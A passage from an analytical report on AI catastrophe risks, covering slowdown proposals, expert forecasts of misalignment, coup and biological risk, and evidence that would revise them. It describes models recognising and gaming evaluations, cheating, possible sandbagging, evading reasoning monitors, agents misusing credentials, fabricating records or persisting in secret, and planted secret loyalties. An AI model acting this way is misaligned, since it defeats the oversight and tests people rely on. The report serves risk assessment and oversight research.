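3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify them.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, and OpenAI followed.

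Amodei thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little point in a slowdown in 2023, because studying the weak models of the time to learn about dangerous ones was, he says, like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Extra time should be more useful now, since the July attack alone gave investigators over a thousand transcripts of agents misbehaving.

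Extra time could help prevent coups if legislatures and courts used it to catch up with the executive, which Barak says has adapted to AI much faster. He doubts they would do so automatically. Governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and AI may look more like climate change until it is too late.

For biological misuse, the benefit of slowing down depends on which developers do it. Suppose closed models would reach a dangerous level in month 12 and open-weight models in month 21. If only the closed-model companies slow down, open-weight developers may still reach that level in month 21, so society would gain no time before anyone can download a dangerous model. It would gain some time if open-weight developers depended on copying the leading models, for example through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The software developer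 Simon Willison notes that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, while denying that it ever wanted a ban on open weights.

Neither of the two most important governments, the American and the Chinese, welcomed Amodei's plan. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of AI governance. Amodei had given China some reason for suspicion. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, so that it cannot overtake the United States during a slowdown. These restrictions may be necessary to persuade Americans, but they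 make agreement with China harder.

The risk of cheating is another reason to refuse a pause. Barak points out that a developer might disguise training as ordinary use of a model, and that inspectors could struggle to tell safety research from work on making models more capable. He still thinks researchers should develop ways to verify a pause, but warns that very intrusive inspections could concentrate power too.

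Some critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. In November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks this objection is weak because the American lead is large enough, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. His answer would show how much of his opposition is about China.

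### Who would control the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition for money makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei made his proposal. Barak similarly warns that a pause could entrench the leading companies, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that already had nuclear weapons.

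The rules could avoid some of this. If every company had to improve at half its former speed, the leader would stay ahead for longer, whereas a temporary ceiling on capability would let the others catch up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level, which fits a ceiling. But a ceiling would also leave several companies at about the same level, ready to race as soon as the government raised it.

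A government that controlled the pace of AI development would gain power by doing so. By late July, the Trump administration had spent two months restricting some advanced models and selectively releasing others, with few rules and little transparency, according to Fortune (2026). An official who decides which companies may train a model and who may use it could arrange exclusive access that would help someone plotting a coup.

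A slowdown that applied only to the public would be the worst kind for coup risk. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public use. This would help against biological misuse, but it would put a few insiders further ahead of everyone else.

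AI development can slow down without becoming more secretive. Barak was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, also calls for complete openness about research and wide access to AI. In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how far AI can improve itself without human involvement. Courts could review decisions made under such a law, which makes it safer than relying on an agreement among companies or a president's personal judgement.

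### Measures that help against more than one risk

Outside evaluators could help against all three risks, though not equally. When OpenAI staff allowed the test run to continue in June 2026, an outside evaluator there might have pressed them to stop it. The same evaluator could help prevent a coup by checking who was using the strongest models and asking why an executive had an exemption. For biological misuse, evaluators can test a company's filters, but they can't prevent misuse of a model after someone has published its weights.

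These benefits depend on what the evaluators can see and who appoints them. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, but thezvi reports that companies have not given them everything an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a company could easily game a written risk report. A commenter on Davidson's post feared that leaders who took coups seriously would install their own allies to supervise AI companies. Evaluators chosen by a president might restrain a company head but are unlikely to restrain the president, so several independent bodies should choose them.

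Strong security against theft keeps dangerous models from terrorists, makes it harder for a foreign power to plant a secret loyalty, and could stop a misaligned system from copying itself to outside computers. It does little against the head of a company, who already has access. It can make a coup easier if it lets fewer employees see what the head is doing. Requiring several people to approve any change to a model would help with both problems. Security also has to cover the company's own agents, since the agents that took over OpenAI's server were already inside.

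Developers could also stop keeping "helpful-only" models, which are versions trained to follow every request. A thief could use one to help make a biological weapon, and an executive could use one to help stage a coup. Evaluators need these models to measure dangerous abilities, but another commenter suggested that developers could make one for each test and delete it afterwards. This would leave no helpful-only model to steal or misuse between tests, although an executive with enough control over training could still make a new one.

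Training models to resist coups on their own initiative is riskier. Barak wants AI to have good character, but he does not want a model to leak classified information because it has decided that its government is abusing its power. A model used in secret work knows little about the outside world and could easily be wrong. A disposition to act against its operators would also be hard to distinguish from misalignment. He would rather give legislators, courts and journalists strong AI so they can oversee the government themselves.

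Screening DNA orders could stop either a terrorist or an AI system from obtaining dangerous material. It does nothing directly about coups, but better screening and faster detection of outbreaks would help indirectly, by weakening the case for restricting access to AI models and giving a leader fewer excuses for emergency powers.

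## Forecasts of when and how badly

Outside evaluators, slower AI development and DNA screening all cost money or delay useful work. How much of each is worthwhile depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it could come. Researchers have asked several hundred experts and forecasters about both. Their probability estimates range from a fraction of 1% to over 20%, largely because they were answering different questions.

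### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The survey began with 272 experts from 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. About four-fifths of the experts stayed to the end.

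The list had 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

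The paper's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities is 21.5% if everyone carries on as before, and 12% if governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. For AI-enabled weapons, a category that also includes cyberattacks, the estimates are 21.0% and 12%. They are 18.0% and 11% for concentration of power, and about 17% and 9% for misalignment. Press accounts gave the 12% figures for dangerous capabilities and weapons, which apply only if those efforts are made.

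The panel thought that fairly ordinary measures could remove almost half the risk in several categories. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined a different set. The researchers also point out that a high estimate has more room to fall than a low one.

The categories match this report's three catastrophes only loosely. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from misuse, misalignment or accident, so an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both that category and weapons. "Power centralization" includes an unfair division of AI's benefits. One expert justified a high rating by saying that the companies developing AI are best placed to profit from it, a concern more about markets than coups.

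The financial threshold also makes the figures hard to read as a death toll, since a wave of cyberattacks could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already did more damage than that every year. They suspect some experts focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

The panel was probably more worried than AI experts in general, since some members had put themselves forward and all of them were rating risks in their own specialities. Earlier research found that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. But the panel finished its work before 2026, and that year's break-ins might have raised its estimate for misalignment. The 95% intervals are wide, from 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and from 12.1% to 24.8% for concentration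 of power, so the order of the top few risks means little.

### Forecasts of biological risk

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert answered 0.3%.

The institute then asked how advances in AI would change that figure. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4% when the question also assumed that leading models had to stay closed and resist attempts to get round their safeguards, and that major economies made DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. Neither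 requirement was met in late 2026. Anyone could download a strong open-weight model, and the new American screening policy applied only to buyers with federal research money.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk for 2028 had already risen fivefold.

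Later forecasts suggest otherwise. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a survey of 77 people about the Active Site laboratory trial. Models had already passed the virology test when the institute first heard about the trial in August 2025, but the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%. The panel was different, and the event was defined slightly differently, to include outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Still, the forecasters evidently did not think the test result justified a forecast near 1.5%.

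Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%, but it was 0.7% for a scenario in which a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

Individual forecasts varied widely around these medians. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The forecasts also cover accidents, such as laboratory leaks, so part of the 0.2% does not involve terrorists and might not involve AI.

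The trial was a rare chance to check forecasts against results. The median superforecaster expected 8% of novices to finish the core tasks without AI and 16% with it, while the median virologist expected 30% and 40%. In the trial, about 7% finished without AI and 5% with it. Afterwards, the 15 most accurate forecasters put the risk of an outbreak at only 0.10%. This is some reason to lean towards the lower estimates, though one trial and a few dozen forecasters can't settle whom to trust.

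*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model, built from historical cases and expert judgement, to estimate the risk from lone attackers. If AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). The report's abstract gives a smaller rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%, and stresses that all the forecasts are very uncertain. The Active Site trial did not show anything close to a ten-point gain, though the AI models it used are now old.

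Estimates are much lower for worse events. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 0.25% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of the world's population by 2030, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Specialists gave 1.22%. One per cent of the population is about 80 million people, or 800 times the institute's threshold. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe.

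### Personal estimates for misalignment and coups

The best-known figure for misalignment is Evan Hubinger's personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, reported in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was publicly agreeing with Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher who resigned from the company in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how investors and lawmakers began asking about odds that only specialists had discussed before.

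Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Hubinger was giving a personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he later said the risk from today's models was low. His 10% estimate is for systems that do not exist yet.

The software engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that most people will treat a number from someone with Hubinger's job as an expert estimate. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold is right about the number, since there is no calculation behind it that anyone could check, and 5% or 25% would have been about as easy to defend. But it does show that Hubinger, who knows the technical work well, is far from reassured, and a vaguer statement would have let readers suppose he meant one in a million.

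Saeri and colleagues cite a much less pessimistic figure from the 2022 tournament, about a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. Hubinger's estimate is over three times as high for a much shorter period. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) describes the conditions that could trigger an AI catastrophe as "insufficiently understood" and calls for more forward-looking assessment.

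Estimates for coups are even weaker. The Delphi figures for concentration of power cover too many things besides coups, and the pseudonymous writer nonplus gave estimates of who might end up controlling humanity's future but acknowledged they were guesses. There were at least 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, or more than three a year. This base rate is somewhat useful for judging coups that AI merely assists, but not for estimating how often someone would succeed with machines in place of soldiers.

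### Why the figures do not compare or add

| Event | Date | Condition | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | By September 2030 | No new measures / pragmatic measures | 21.5% / 12% | Saeri and colleagues |
| Catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | By September 2030 | No new measures / pragmatic measures | 21.0% / 12% | Saeri and colleagues |
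| Catastrophic harm from concentration of power | By September 2030 | No new measures / pragmatic measures | 18.0% / 11% | Saeri and colleagues |
| Catastrophic harm from misalignment | By September 2030 | No new measures / pragmatic measures | About 17% / 9% | Saeri and colleagues |
| Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | During 2028 | None | 0.3% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Same | During 2028 | AI matches a top virology team | 1.5% | Forecasting Research Institute |
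| Same | During 2028 | Half of non-experts can make influenza, without / with safeguards and screening | 1.25% / 0.4% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Human-caused outbreak with over 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | During 2028 | After the 2025 trial / if a repeat finds fivefold uplift | 0.2% / 0.7% | Parry and colleagues |
| Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | Any one year | Without / with the AI abilities described above | 0.15% / 1.0% | *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* |
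| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people | By 2030 | None; superforecasters / specialists | 0.25% / 1.22% | *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* |
| AI kills all humans | By about 2036 | None; Hubinger's personal view | Over 10% | Axios |

A risk of 0.3% a year is about 1.5% over five years, the period the Delphi panel's forecast covers. The panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is still 14 times as high, even though its threshold for deaths is ten times higher.

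Part of that gap comes from the financial losses and cyberattacks that the Delphi category includes. Another part may come from averaging, because Saeri and colleagues report means while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. A few very worried experts can raise the mean far above the median. If nine experts say 1% and one says 50%, the median is 1% but the mean is 5.9%. The rest of the gap presumably reflects real disagreement, but the published figures don't show how much.

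Saeri and colleagues warn against comparing their results with those of forecasting tournaments. One tournament counted only events that killed around 800 million people, and its estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

Adding the figures is more misleading than comparing them. The Delphi estimates for dangerous capabilities, weapons and concentration of power sum to 60.5%, which would be the chance of at least one catastrophe only if no two could happen together. The chance would be about 49% if the three were independent, and could be as low as 21.5% if they all described the same few disasters. The panel did not estimate this combined chance, but its categories overlap by design, so the lower part of the range is more plausible.

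### Whether AI research will speed itself up

Timing accounts for much of the disagreement about the risk of extinction. Suppose two people agree that superintelligent AI, if anyone builds it, has a 20% chance of killing everyone soon afterwards. One thinks there is a 60% chance that it will exist within the decade, so she puts the risk of extinction in that period at 12%. The other thinks there is a 10% chance, so he puts the risk at 2%.

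The AI Futures Project is among those who expect superintelligence early. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI overtaking the best human programmers in early 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario described one plausible course of events, and its authors' median dates were somewhat later. At the other end, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports that the median expert expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance of being true. The institute's standard for AGI is also demanding, since AI would have to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could automate AI research long before it met that standard.

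The two sides disagree mainly about whether an intelligence explosion is near. AI that helps with AI research speeds up progress, but improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

Suppose it takes 12 months to double how good AI is at research. If each later doubling takes 30% less time than the one before, five doublings take about 33 months, and any number of them would take less than 40 months. If each takes 20% longer, because ideas are running out faster than AI can compensate, five doublings take more than seven years.

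Experiments could also slow the process. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments to run, AI that writes code ten times faster makes the whole job only about 1.8 times faster. Even writing code instantly would only double the speed. Those who expect an intelligence explosion reply that better AI will also choose better experiments and need fewer of them. That is plausible, but the size of the effect is an empirical question, and most of the relevant data is inside AI companies.

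Some people who can see that data have become more confident. According to Financial Express, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had strengthened his belief that the current pace could extend into self-improvement. Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research also supports this view. Both companies have an interest in appearing close to a breakthrough, although in late 2026 such claims also invited calls for regulation.

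Trends in what AI agents can do offer some outside evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's time horizons at 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, it would take about two and a half years to go from 16 hours, the horizon in spring 2026, to tasks that take a person a full working year. It would take about four years at seven months per doubling, the average METR found for 2019 to 2025. Both estimates fall well before 2050, so someone who expects AGI in 2050 has to believe that the trend will slow down, or that finishing long, well-defined tasks is very different from doing a job.

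The biology forecasts give some support to both camps. Experts thought AI would need at least five more years to match top virologists on a written test, but it needed only months. The forecasters in the second survey overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. Experts may therefore underestimate how soon AI will do well on tests, yet overestimate how soon that ability will have practical effects.

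*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, emphasises this gap between what AI can do and the effect it has, and argues that AI will spread much as electricity and computers did. Inventing a method, building a reliable product and getting people to reorganise their work around it are separate processes, and the last is usually the slowest. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill people, because regulators and managers want proof that a system is safe.

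This argument is strong for most of the economy, and the slow progress of military drones supports it, but it is more reassuring about some of the three catastrophes than others. Robot armies and automated ministries have to spread before they can help anyone stage a coup, so slow adoption would delay that risk by years. Slow adoption offers less protection against bioterrorism, because a terrorist needs only one working model and a laboratory. The comparison with electricity is weakest for the feedback between AI and AI research, because AI companies can use their own systems for research without waiting for customers or regulators.

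### Amodei's forecast of 2023

In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could already fill in some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that AI would be able to fill in all of them, enabling many more people to carry out large attacks, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place. That period ended in the summer of 2026.

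He was right about the direction of AI's abilities, since the leading models now beat human experts on the virology test, as NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* reports. Whether AI can supply *all* the missing pieces is still unknown. The Active Site trial, which took place at the early end of the range he forecast, found no clear sign that it can, and no one has published a laboratory result for the models of 2026.

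No large biological attack made possible by AI is publicly known to have occurred. The absence of an attack is weak evidence about the capability Amodei described in his testimony, because he was forecasting what people would be able to do, not that anyone would do it. His warning was also conditional on a lack of safeguards, and the leading developers strengthened theirs in 2025.

Almost no result could have proved him wrong, because he gave no probability for his "substantial risk" and named no test for whether AI had filled in every step. Other forecasts have the same weakness. The median forecasts in *AI and Biological Risk* were that AI would be able to "support" novices in acquiring and using biological weapons by late 2025, and experts in developing new ones by late 2026. But "support" could arguably mean anything from correcting one mistake in a procedure to guiding a novice from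 start to finish. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about matching a team of virologists was much less ambitious, but within months it was clear that most of the experts had got it wrong.

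## Observations that would raise or lower the estimates

An observation is evidence about a risk only if it is more likely, or less likely, when the risk is high than when it is low. A chatbot writing a threatening poem on request should hardly change estimates of the risk of an AI takeover, because harmless models write such poems too.

### Quiet years and passed tests

If catastrophes of one kind happen at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of three years without one is e^(−3r), which is about 5% when *r* is 1. Three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year, which no serious forecaster believes. The chance of three such years is 94% at a rate of 2% a year and over 99% at 0.2%, so they barely help to distinguish between two estimates that differ tenfold. Ruling out a rate of 1% a year would take about 300 years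 without a catastrophe, which is longer than AI will stay the same.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios of disasters that have never happened, and that separate insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The American government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The underwriters' probabilities may still be poor, but a detailed scenario shows which early steps to watch for.

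A passed safety test can be weak evidence too. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model passes the test 80% of the time and a safe one 95%. Out of 1,000 such models, 80 of the 100 dangerous ones would pass, along with 855 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 935 that pass, 80 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the probability of danger only to about 8.6%. Of the 65 that fail, 20 are dangerous, so a failure raises it to about 31%.

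Ten passes on independent tests would lower the estimated probability that a model is dangerous to about 2%. But a dangerous model could pass all ten by recognising that it is being tested and behaving well. If this raised its pass rate to 95%, the same as a safe model's, no number of passes would lower the estimate.

### Models that recognise tests

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest closed model from each company did better than its predecessors. Because the question pointed the models towards the possibility of a test, Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit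 on what the same models would notice unprompted. They also assumed that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether agents respect warnings they come across during a task. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57% to 84% of the test cases, the models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, compared with 5% to 24% of the real cases.

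The purpose that models attributed to the test seems to have mattered most. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, compared with 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling models they were in a test made no significant difference, but naming a purpose, right or wrong, changed the results a great deal. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, but the finding suggests that the 80% and 95% in the example above could each be too high or too low.

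Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, may behave in the more worrying way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, it cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by mentioning that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

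Anthropic's own measurements point the same way. Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during audits and judged that in 43% of transcripts the model took the situation for a test and let that shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not report whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made. Without that information, a reader can't tell which way to correct the audit's results.

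Other studies disagree about how much a model's remarks about being in a test affect its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which such remarks had little effect on open-weight models' answers, and another in which they made the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. Training can also make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses training by OpenAI that made models act covertly less often but also made them more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising the tests. According to research cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a model can also behave more safely because it learned about safety tests in training, without ever mentioning one.

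The obvious remedy is to compare test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but only the developer has those records. OpenAI said in December that it also uses AI agents to search for bad behaviour in its models. Those agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. Their findings depend on how much access and computing power they get, and do not show how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

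### Signs of worsening or milder misalignment

The worst sign short of a catastrophe would be a group of agents that survived in secret from one generation of models to the next. In July the agents shared a task and barely hid from people. If a newer model joined such a group despite having different work, and helped conceal it, that would be strong evidence for the first two steps of Cotra's path to takeover and a reason to expect a takeover attempt sooner and on a larger scale.

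*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes several traces that hidden agents might leave, including unauthorised training runs, tampered training data and falsified safety experiments. It says developers should be able to account for any large use of computing power by their own agents.

An inspection that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a problem that was there. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a company has a hidden deployment. If they would find one 90% of the time and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If they would find one only 20% of the time, it falls to about 8%. Inspectors can estimate the detection rate by planting harmless imitations and counting how many the company's monitors catch. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra explains that METR has begun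 similar tests, in which it tries to get bad behaviour past companies' monitoring.

It would also help to know whether cheating stops when developers remove its cause. Cotra wants them to remove the training tasks that reward cheating, since penalising only the cheats they catch may teach models to cheat less visibly. If models trained without those tasks kept to their permissions in unfamiliar situations, misalignment would look much more like an ordinary engineering fault. If they still collected credentials they didn't need, bad tasks would not fully explain the problem. The research model from the July attack would be ideal for these experiments, but OpenAI has closed off access to it, which Cotra considers a mistake.

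Public scores for cheating are easier to get but harder to interpret. Gray Swan, a company that says it pays for its own public tests, found rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's tests but in about 30% of runs on a benchmark that peralice's group is developing. A low rate on one set of tasks is therefore modest evidence, and low rates on several sets that the developer had never seen would be much stronger evidence.

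The most useful number for judging timing is how much AI speeds up AI research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that METR estimated AI made progress inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 2.3. A figure of four or five a year from now would support those who expect an intelligence explosion, while one still near two would support the sceptics. Anthropic, whose own threshold is a doubling, stated that Mythos 5.2 did not reach it. A day later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Both statements could be accurate, but they show how much depends on a developer's judgement when the measurement is close to the threshold.

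### Signs that a coup is becoming easier

The risk of a coup depends most on how many people have to agree before a government can use force in its own capital. The risk would come sooner if a military or police unit had machines that could hold a parliament building for several days on one commander's order. A display of flying drones would not be enough to show this, because the unit would also have to refuel, repair and replace its machines without staff who might refuse. Laws requiring several officials to approve any large operation would suggest a later or milder risk, especially if the army had held exercises in which one official refused and the machines stayed where they were. It would be a bad sign if a government gave such machines to its riot police before its border troops.

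Contests between researchers could show how well auditors find secret loyalties. One team would plant a loyalty in some models but not others, and a second team would try to identify the models that had one. Lamerton and Roger did this with fairly small models and auditors who mostly asked the models questions. If auditors who could also examine the training data and the models' internal workings still missed loyalties in the largest models, estimates should rise. If they found nearly all of them, estimates should fall, provided real auditors had the same access. The number of loyalties companies find in their own models is a poor substitute because it leaves out the well-hidden ones.

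A growing gap between the models inside a company and those the public can use would make exclusive access more dangerous. METR's estimate for Anthropic concerned a model newer than Mythos 5.2, and thezvi reports that the early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The gap is modest, and thezvi considers the newer model reasonably close in ability to Mythos 5.2. The danger also depends on how long the company waits before release and how many people have full access in the meantime. A year's delay with access limited to a dozen people would be far worse than a three-month delay with access for a thousand.

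In April 2025, the American and British government institutes that test AI could not monitor models that companies used only internally, according to Clymer and colleagues. They suggested continuous testing of those models and interviews with technical staff. Interviews are cheap, and an executive would find it hard to get several hundred engineers to tell the same false story.

### Signs in biology

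Repeating the Active Site trial with current models would provide the most useful single result. A trial of 150 people, split evenly between two groups, would very probably detect the gap that Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about, 25% success with AI against 5% without it. That would be about 19 successes in the AI group and four in the other.

An increase from 5% to 10% would be much harder to detect. Researchers would need more than 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, which would cost over $10 million at the first trial's cost per person. A small repeat of the trial with no clear effect would therefore be evidence against a dramatic increase in novices' abilities, but not against a doubling.

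Help for trained scientists matters more for estimates of severity. Anthropic gave teams of experts a 16-hour exercise using Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A jump in feasibility would be more alarming than a further increase in time saved, because an attacker needs a plan that can work. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its higher biological threshold, and thezvi agrees but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have crossed it.

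A low score on a biology test is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of these tests, and the blogger thezvi worries in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. He offers no direct evidence of it, but the worry is reasonable because OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning.

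Researchers could also place another test order with DNA suppliers, as in the MIT study, once the new federal screening rules take full effect. The average refusal rate would matter less than whether any supplier shipped the order, because an attacker needs only one. Researchers could also record how many suppliers reported the order to the authorities, since reporting makes an attacker who tries several suppliers more likely to get caught.

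### Who could collect the evidence

| Observation | Who could collect it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Agents persisting in secret across model generations | Developers' security staff and outside inspectors | Company secrecy; agents may have altered the records |
| Differences between behaviour in tests and in real use | Developers, or outsiders with anonymised records | Users' privacy; reliance on developers' own reports |
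| Cheating after developers remove bad training tasks | Developers and outside researchers | Cost; trade secrets |
| Armed units that need no human consent | Legislators, military inspectors, journalists | Military secrecy |
| Planted loyalties that auditors miss | Universities, using open-weight models; developers, using closed ones | Access to training data and internal workings |
| The gap between internal and public models | Government institutes, outside evaluators, staff | Company secrecy |
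| Novices' success with current models | Non-profits such as Active Site | Cost; models age before the results appear |
| Help for trained scientists | Developers and government laboratories | Danger of the work; shortage of experts |
| Suppliers' response to dangerous DNA orders | NIST and independent biosecurity groups | Legal risk; no authority over foreign suppliers |

Most of these observations need a developer's cooperation, so evaluators embedded in companies are an important source of evidence. Besides testing monitors, METR has investigated incidents and measured the pace of research on companies' premises, and it wants to start assessing how companies train their models. It works under contracts, which companies can refuse. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, doubts that companies will volunteer the details of their training, since these may be their most valuable secrets. Cotra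 suggests that companies publish their general training principles and let outside experts check whether they follow them. She also thinks governments could decide that the public's need for the information outweighs companies' need for secrecy.

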